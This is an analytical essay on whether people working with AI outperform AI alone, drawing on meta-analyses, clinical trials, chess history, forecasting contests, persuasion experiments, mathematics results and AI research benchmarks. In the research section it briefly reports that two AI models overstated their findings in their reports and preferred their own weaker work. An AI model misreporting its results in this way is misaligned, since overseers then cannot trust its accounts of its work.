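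For augmentation, g was 0.64, a fairly large gain. For synergy, it was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), meaning that, on average, the better of the person or the AI alone scored higher than the two together.

This average combines two opposite patterns. When people were better than AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When AI was better than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design, the same pool of participants and AI of the same accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people with AI were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%.

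Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgment matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations they studied.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and keep adding new studies. The October 26, 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes, each a measured difference between two conditions. Almost none of its studies were in the first meta-analysis.

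| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes used to measure synergy | 370 | 171 |

The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that people have become worse partners for AI. Its confidence interval, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the earlier one, and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. But there is no sign that people work better with chatbots than they did with older systems, even though a chatbot can answer questions about its reasoning.

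The method is also slightly unfair to the human-AI pair. If researchers use the better of the two separate scores as the standard, they will sometimes pick one that was higher only by luck, so the standard is a little too high. This probably explains little of the pair's shortfall where AI is far ahead, because luck then hardly affects which of the two scores higher.

Dividing the work between people and AI may help. In the 2026 data, synergy was higher when they handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). This evidence is weak, because the researchers tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and the division of work was not randomly assigned across experiments. In the 2024 data, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

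The reasoning behind dividing the work is sound, however. Suppose a job has two halves. AI scores 90 on the first and 60 on the second, while a person scores 70 and 80. Each averages 75 alone, but if the AI does the first half and the person does the second, the average is 85. Suppose a new model then scores 90 and 85. Giving the person the second half would lower the average from 87.5 to 85. Dividing the work therefore produces synergy only while people are better than the AI at some part of it.

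### When a pair can win

A simple case shows why the better partner's lead matters so much. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and a person with 70%. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong about a question because the AI is wrong about it. In 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 630 | 70 |
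| Person wrong | 270 | 30 |

The two agree on 660 questions and disagree on 340, or 34%. If she accepts every answer on which they agree, she gets 630 of those right. To beat the AI's total of 900, she has to choose the right answer in more than 270 of the 340 disagreements, or about 79%. Always choosing the AI's answer would get her exactly 270. If she chose correctly every time, she would reach 970, so the pair has a lot to gain in principle.

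A person who is right 70% of the time might expect to get 79% right with the AI's help. But the questions on which she and the AI disagree are much harder for her than the full set, because her answer is right on only 70 of those 340 questions, or 21%.

When a person can replace an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions with her own, each correct override adds one right answer to the AI's total, and each mistaken one removes one. She therefore beats the AI alone only if more than half of her overrides are correct. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that this holds for yes-or-no questions in general, whether or not the errors are independent. The proof assumes that the AI is more accurate than the person and that she doesn't change answers on which they agree.

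Suppose she overrides the AI only when she feels sure, which happens in half of the 70 disagreements where she is right and in 10% of the 270 where she is wrong. She then makes 35 correct overrides and 27 mistaken ones, which brings the total correct to 908. If she feels sure in 20% of the 270 instead, she makes 54 mistaken overrides, and the total drops to 881. To do better than the AI alone, she has to be about four times as likely to override when she is right as when she is wrong.

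The requirement rises steeply as the AI improves, even if the person stays at 70%:

| AI's accuracy | Share of questions on which they disagree | She must pick the right side in more than | How many times likelier she must be to override when right than when wrong | Best possible score together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 50% | 1 | 91% |
| 80% | 38% | 63% | 1.7 | 94% |
| 90% | 34% | 79% | 3.9 | 97% |
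| 95% | 32% | 89% | 8.1 | 98.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 98% | 42 | 99.7% |

A person who is ten times more likely to override an AI when she is right than when she is wrong improves the results if the AI is 95% accurate but worsens them if it is 99% accurate, even though her skill and judgement are the same in both cases.

The assumption that their errors are independent is also optimistic, because some cases mislead people and AI alike. Suppose she answers correctly only 20 of the 100 questions the AI gets wrong, instead of 70, while her overall accuracy stays at 70%. They now disagree on 240 questions, and even picking the right answer every time they disagree would raise the total correct only from 900 to 920. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.36. If it were about 0.51, she would be wrong every time the AI was, so her answers could never correct it.

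Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, consider error correlation together with how well each partner's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Under their model of how confidence arises, no rule for combining the two partners' answers and confidence levels into one decision can beat the better partner once error correlation passes a certain level. This is because, when errors are highly correlated, the two disagree mostly on questions where neither has good evidence, so their confidence is little help in choosing between them. The paper's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual accuracy of people paired with image-recognition models. Its simple formula for the level applies only when both partners are close to guessing, so it can't be used for the example above.

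These results don't cover conversations in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither had at first. Campagner and colleagues include a small study of seven orthopaedic doctors who looked for spinal fractures with an AI system. Ten times, the doctors reached the right diagnosis after they and the AI had both been wrong. But 16 times they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared. Doctors with the AI were still more accurate (88%) than the doctors alone (79%) or the AI alone (78%), because the doctors' overrides of the AI were right 45 times and wrong nine times.

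This was one of seven clinical studies in which Campagner and colleagues counted such decisions. In three of them, doctors working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, and the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors alone, and doctors working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. For example, twelve radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI 440 times, 238 of them wrongly. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

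Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that the doctors corrected the AI often, though not selectively enough. The radiologists kept their first diagnosis in 87% of disagreements, and doctors in all four losing studies did so at least two-thirds of the time. The AI in these four studies was simulated, so doctors might treat a real system differently. Both studies that used a real system showed synergy, though the doctors in them were also more accurate than the AI.

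### Doctors with AI

Recent medical trials mostly use language models and written or simulated cases. In the newest, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026), nine primary care doctors received 200 written cases. They first wrote a plan with their usual references, then saw advice from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. The share of plans that followed clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. By the same grading, the doctors improved 51 plans and made six worse.

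A later Gemini model working alone scored 84.6% on a much larger set of cases from the same source. This suggests AI alone might be ahead, but the figures come from different models and cases. The grading also favours AI. Guidelines list many tests and precautions, and a model can easily include them all, while doctors tend to write short plans and put off tests that will probably find nothing. More than half of the cases also involved hospital or specialist care, which is outside these doctors' usual work. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

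*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant that listens to the consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and a computer decided at random whether they could see the assistant's suggestions. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it.

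The assistant also ran during the consultations where doctors worked without AI, with its output hidden from them, so the researchers could see how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own. When the assistant's top diagnosis was wrong, the doctors' first choice matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they couldn't. This suggests that the AI misled some of them, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

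The largest of these trials is in a 2026 update of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 cases from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. Each of 101 American generalists worked on two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with anything they liked. Doctors did better with AI than without it, but still scored below the leading models working alone.

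The doctors lost most visibly by ignoring good advice. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added the appropriate recommendations they left out, the combined answers would have outperformed both the doctors and the AI as used. So the doctors knew things the AI had missed. But this calculation uses the specialists' grading to decide which recommendations were appropriate, and a doctor treating a patient doesn't have that grading. It shows how well a doctor could do by judging the AI's advice perfectly, like the 970 in the earlier example.

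*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports that doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it after AI advice in only 35% to 47% of cases.

In a 2025 trial of reports on electromyography, a test of the electrical activity in muscles, doctors scored 0.94 out of 1 both with and without AI, according to *AI-Based EMG Reporting*. The AI alone scored 0.70. The doctors apparently didn't need its help, and it didn't mislead them.

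*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians from earlier in 2025, used an assistant that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with traditional resources, 82% when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

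*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in which an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4, helped much less. Doctors with the chatbot scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The two studies used different cases and doctors, so the comparison is loose, but pointing out disagreements plausibly makes good advice harder to ignore.

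The next table orders some of these results by how far the AI was ahead of the unaided person. Scores are percentages, and the last column is the joint score minus the better of the other two scores.

| Task | Source | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55 | 73 | 69 | −4 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* | 74 | About 90 | 76 | About −14 |
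| Diagnosis with comments on disagreements | *From Tool to Teammate* | 75 | 90 | 82 to 85 | −8 to −5 |
| Knee scans | Campagner and colleagues | 76 | 80 | 77 | −3 |
| Spinal X-rays | Campagner and colleagues | 79 | 78 | 88 | +9 |
| Bowel examinations | Campagner and colleagues | 77 | 73 | 80 | +3 |
| Birds | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 |
| Electromyography reports | *AI-Based EMG Reporting* | 94 | 70 | 94 | 0 |

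In these examples, synergy appears only where the person is modestly better than the AI. This fits the arithmetic above, because a person needs little judgement to gain from a partner who is about as good and makes different mistakes. If AI keeps improving, tasks should move up the table, and adding a person should start to make results worse well before AI stops making mistakes that the person could have caught. But eight examples are too few to establish where that point lies, and better ways of working with AI could move it.

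### What the experiments leave out

The most realistic trials usually do not test AI alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. The trial measured the effect of AI assistance on an outcome that matters to patients, and any benefit was probably modest.

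Without an AI-only comparison, the study can't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI. The published result is consistent with the AI alone failing 1% of the patients, in which case the clinicians made its care worse, or 10%, in which case they prevented many failures. Researchers are unlikely to leave thousands of real patients to AI alone to find out, but they could record what the AI would have done for each patient and have experts grade it later without knowing its source. This would miss anything that depends on how a patient responds to treatment, but it would be much more informative than having no comparison.

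Many laboratory studies also fail to test AI alone, although this is easier to do in a laboratory. The 2026 meta-analysis could measure augmentation in 451 experiments but synergy in only 54. Those 54 may be unusual, since researchers can measure AI alone only on tasks it can finish without help. The synergy figures therefore leave out tasks that people and AI can do only together. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from choices among fixed options. Open-ended work, such as writing, showed a gain of 0.19 instead of a loss, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

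There is especially little evidence on doctors working with language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Its estimate of how AI assistance affects diagnostic accuracy is based on two of these, and the confidence interval runs from a twelfth of the accuracy without AI to 33 times that accuracy. In the studies that also tested AI alone, doctors with AI didn't always do better than AI alone.

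Published studies also describe old models. The Spanish trial of September 2026 used an assistant built on GPT-4o, and the 2026 meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which adds further delay. Its researchers read the papers with GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable than the AI in trials like the Spanish one. Newer models would probably score higher alone, which would make synergy harder to achieve.

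In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined an experiment in which people who consulted a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people without it. They concluded that this was probably partly because the participants knew facts that the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, so better models may take away one of the easiest ways for people to help.

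The people in these experiments could improve too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants attended a single session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases. Participants were told which answers were right in only ten of the 74 papers, so most had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

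Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, synergy was clearly negative without feedback, at −0.31, and positive with it, at 0.30, but the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes and could be due to chance. No study in the collection randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the results.

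Feedback can also raise synergy by teaching people to defer to the AI or to recognize its mistakes. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow the better-performing AI when they had useful signals about its reliability. Learning only to defer can raise synergy no higher than zero. To get above zero, people have to learn which of the AI's answers are wrong. An experiment would need to track their overrides over weeks or months to show whether they can.

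## How long people kept adding value in chess, forecasting, persuasion, mathematics and research

Chess players have had decades to learn when to overrule an AI, while most participants in experiments get a single session. For about 17 years after a computer first won a match against the world champion, people with computers seem to have played better than computers alone. By the end of that period, the programs were so strong that people had hardly any mistakes left to correct.

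Chess is the only one of these five fields in which AI has surpassed both unaided experts and people who use AI. In the other four, AI has caught up with unaided experts only recently or hasn't caught up yet, so nobody knows how long people who use it will stay ahead.

### Chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov tried out a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

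Topalov evidently gained more from his computer than Kasparov did from his. But no computer played alone, so the match couldn't show whether either man was better than his computer.

The freestyle chess tournaments that began in 2005 were open to people, computers and any combination of the two. In June of that year, Hydra, a machine built only to play chess, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5½ to ½. But in the first freestyle tournament, also in 2005, Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop, according to Kasparov. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament using three computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill in getting the machines to look deeply at the right positions.

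Within a year, AI alone easily beat an elite player who had no computer, but lost to weaker players who had one. People continued to matter in chess for about a decade after the match against Adams, so that match did not prove they were no longer needed.

It is harder to say when people stopped contributing. The writer Kevin Kelly reports in *The Inevitable* (2016) that in a freestyle tournament in 2014, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers alone won 42. This suggests that people still helped, but total wins depend on how many of each kind entered, and the teams may have had faster hardware. Some observers think people had stopped adding value by about 2013, while Kasparov was still defending partnership between people and computers in 2017. Whichever side had the advantage by then, it was probably small. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people add almost nothing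 in chess today.

A simple calculation shows why small human errors became so damaging. Suppose a player overrules a near-perfect program twice in each game, and one in ten of these decisions is a losing mistake. She loses 19% of her games through these mistakes (1 − 0.9²). Her other overrides would have to win many extra games to make up for this, but there are few games in which she could improve on a near-perfect program's result.

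Correspondence chess gives people a very good chance to contribute, because players have days to think about each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use any program they like. At the top level, nearly all games now end in draws. This could be because people add nothing to the programs, or because chess is a draw whenever both sides play well, in which case even a brilliant idea can't win the game. The results can't show which explanation is right, because computers don't enter these championships on their own. Either way, a player who only copied the program's moves would probably draw most games too.

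### Forecasting

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple tools. AI has since matched the best forecasters, but there is no good evidence yet that it has surpassed them.

The most widely reported test is ForecastBench, which scores people's and AI systems' forecasts of future events. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9, the best AI system's as 68.8 and an ordinary person's as 62.8. A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. You could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 (0.311 squared), and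 62.8 to about 0.138.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It even ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgement about one-off events, but the institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI.

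The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams have done better than individuals in randomised trials. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is correct. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction was mainly about teams, so forecasts that individuals made in 2024 can't refute it.

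Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the markets. In an earlier round of ForecastBench, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. A system that copies prices can score well without using any judgement of its own. An AI system that the Financial Times tested on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions only matched the market, while superforecasters have beaten it. Before the cut of September 2025, for example, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s.

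The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The AI systems couldn't see the professionals' answers. If an event happens, the AI team's score is

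score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The table gives results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third column converts each score into how much less probability, on average, the AI team gave to what happened.

| Season | AI team's average score | Probability shortfall | Clear win for the professionals? |
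|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

The AI systems made almost no progress relative to the professionals for a year, then nearly closed the gap by the following spring. The change since then is too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

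This is the best test so far of Kapoor and Narayanan's forecasting prediction, and the result is consistent with it. AI did not outperform a team of trained people. But the questions covered technology, business and sport as well as geopolitics, so either side could have led on geopolitics alone without the average showing it.

The reasoning behind the prediction is less certain. If people are already close to the best possible accuracy, AI should stop improving once it reaches their level, and the next few seasons should produce scores near zero. If AI goes well past zero, the limit applied only to people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, calls this a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. At the time, Metaculus users gave an AI system only a 15% chance of winning the summer's main tournament, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville's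 *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by August 20 an AI system was in first place and AI held five of the top ten positions. A mid-season lead in one tournament involves a lot of luck, but the users may have underestimated AI.

Superforecasters probably still have an advantage over AI on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. These are often the questions that matter to decision-makers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on them in November 2026, but they had no new measurements.

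Few of these comparisons record whether the people used AI. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If Metaculus's professionals do too, AI alone has matched professionals assisted by AI. But the AI they use may be weaker than the specialised systems they compete against, so they might pull ahead again if they had those systems.

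Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, directly compared people, AI models, and people assisted by AI. This was a small pilot study with students and local residents rather than trained forecasters. Participants worked in teams of three, and each person forecast the answers to ten questions from a prediction market. Some teams had one of four language models, and each model also answered the questions alone. Ming later sorted the assisted people into three groups by how they had used the AI. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always saying 50% would score 25.

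| Forecaster | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| AI alone, best two models | – | 4.6 |
| The prediction market | – | 3.5 |

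Across all 42 assisted people, the average error was about 13.6, slightly lower than for people without AI and far higher than for AI alone. This matches the usual pattern in the meta-analyses. The people who checked an existing guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Apparently the AI made them more confident without making them more accurate.

The nine who reasoned with the AI were the exception, because they beat even the best models. They also scored higher than the other assisted people on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's perspective. But nine people who shared teams and answered ten questions each could easily have been lucky, and Ming did not assign anyone to a way of working. Their advantage over the four models' average was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Ming is preparing a larger study. If the result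 holds up, the average assisted person is a poor guide to what the best assisted people can do, and OpenAI's definition of superintelligence concerns the best.

AI forecasts already cost far less than human ones. Astral Codex Ten describes asking an AI system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 212 sources, took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, so for nearly all everyday questions the realistic alternative to an AI forecast is no forecast.

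### Persuasion

AI has passed trained people at persuasion in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), written partly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. The experts included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when they chose the issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

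In the last experiment, which aimed to raise real money for Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could produce and how fast. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could tie with it. Kapoor and Narayanan had not expected speed to matter much in persuasion, but it mattered a great deal, at least in written conversation.

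Their prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and giving to charity doesn't clearly count as that, so the experiment doesn't refute it. A donor to Save the Children loses money but may be glad to have given it, unlike someone who hands her savings to a fraudster. The obvious experiment would have AI and professional con artists compete to do real harm, which would be unethical.

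Still, the prediction now looks likely to be wrong. The opponents were properly trained, the lead was large, and the measure was what people did rather than what they said. The prediction can be right only if AI's advantage shrinks a lot when the request becomes harmful, for example because people become suspicious and stop reading. Kapoor and Narayanan haven't given a reason to expect this to affect AI more than it affects people.

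The experiments did not include canvassers assisted by AI. A canvasser who pasted in the AI's messages would presumably raise about as much as the AI, and one who rewrote them would lose some of the speed that made them effective. Canvassers could probably still add something on a doorstep, where the conversation is spoken and the speaker's identity matters.

### Mathematics

AI alone has now solved problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for decades, but people have quickly improved on its solutions. People and AI divided the work differently in two results from October 2026.

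The first is about 3-SAT, the problem of whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for any method, the exponent in the number of steps must rise in proportion to n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent grew like the square root of n, for instance, 10,000 variables would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 with no human input.

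The second result concerns two other standard problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Most experts believed that the number of steps had to grow roughly with the square of the list's length for the first problem and with the cube of the number of points for the second. An internal Anthropic model proved that both problems can be solved in slightly fewer steps. The computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026). The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. For a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1% of the steps, so the result matters for theory but not for practical software.

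In the 3-SAT case, an Anthropic model that the public didn't have, working alone, beat the whole field, including researchers who could use any AI model on sale. This shows only that AI surpassed people with a weaker assistant. Other researchers with the same model might also have found the method, if only by asking the model for it.

In the 3SUM case, two experts working from the AI's proof produced something better than the AI had. This looks like synergy, but there is no record of what the model would have produced if Anthropic had asked it to spend the same effort improving its own proof. People may also have contributed after the 3-SAT result. OpenAI published its own refutation of the hypothesis on October 26, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

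The following month, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and of a more general version of it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that a separate proof of the general version, which people had found without AI, was announced the same day. The two proofs don't give a fair measure of how much AI helps, because nobody knows how the efforts compared in time and money. But they do suggest that unaided people could still match an assisted mathematician on one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

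Famous successes also don't show how often AI fails. First Proof, a project led by mathematicians, therefore tests AI on ten research problems that people have solved but not yet published. In the June 2026 round, the best model got six or seven of the ten right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In October the organisers tested five newer systems, including one built on GPT-6 Astra alone and one that Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that each system had one attempt per problem, with no further help. About 30 experts then graded the answers without knowing who had written them, giving separate marks for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work.

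This is a good test of AI alone but a poor comparison with people. The organisers accept only problems that someone has already solved in at most 12 pages, so people score ten out of ten by design, and a problem that AI can solve and people can't would never appear. Giving the same ten problems to other mathematicians and letting half of them use AI would be more informative.

Mathematicians also want more than correctness. If a proof is valid but almost unreadable, they still have to work out why the theorem is true and where else the idea applies, which is roughly what simplifying a proof involves. AI might soon be better at this too, but progress will be harder to measure and perhaps slower, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is illuminating.

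### Research and office work

Most research has no equivalent of a computer-checked proof, and here AI alone is still behind. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but did not fully succeed. Their results are less informative because they already knew of the human method.

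An earlier experiment suggests the difficulty isn't mainly technical. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble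 picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

That last weakness matters most for whether people can still contribute. A company that wants to replace the person who checks the AI's work needs an AI that can check it, and a model that prefers its own weaker draft can't. Developers could probably fix this before they fix the lack of original ideas, because examples of good and bad drafts are easier to collect than examples of discoveries.

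OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

An increase in the success rate from 23% to 46% can save much more than twice as much time, because researchers have to check every result at either rate. Suppose they hand over 100 tasks that would each take them three hours, spend half an hour checking each result and redo the failures themselves. At the March rate of 23%, they spend 281 hours instead of 300 and save 19. At the October rate of 46%, they spend 212 hours and save 88. This assumes that they spot every failure and learn nothing from failed attempts, which won't be quite true. The success rates also depend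 on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If they now trust the agents with harder ones, the real improvement is greater than it looks.

None of these studies compares AI alone with people who use the same AI. OpenAI's figures compare AI only with the requirements of the task. Epoch AI's October test compares AI with a method that researchers invented, perhaps with the help of older models. Its November test comes closest, since the employees who set the standard presumably use AI in their work. But it didn't measure how well those employees do the same tasks with Fable 5.2.

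OpenAI's spending is better evidence that assisted people are still ahead of AI alone. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company that could get the same research from the AI alone would have little reason to pay the researcher as well. It might keep some researchers for a while out of caution or to learn from them, but it is unlikely to keep a whole department for those reasons.

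In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) thinks people are still better than AI at identifying important questions rather than merely tractable ones, at understanding the physical world, and at the unwritten know-how of experiments. King built two of the first robots to do laboratory research with little human help, and expects machines to make Nobel-quality discoveries before 2050. His list of human strengths is expert judgement rather than measurement, but it fits Epoch AI's results on original ideas and key findings.

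### Why people dropped out of chess first

| Field | AI alone against unaided experts | AI alone against assisted experts | How soon it is clear who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Ahead since about 1997 | At least level since some time after 2014 | At the end of the game |
| Forecasting | Level in 2026 | Possibly level, if the professionals used AI | When the event happens or doesn't |
| Persuasion in text | Ahead in 2026 | Not tested | Within minutes, for a donation |
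| Mathematics | Ahead on some famous problems | Ahead on 3-SAT, but only of people with weaker models | Quickly for correctness, slowly for importance |
| Research and office work | Behind on most tasks tested | Probably behind | After months, and judges may disagree |

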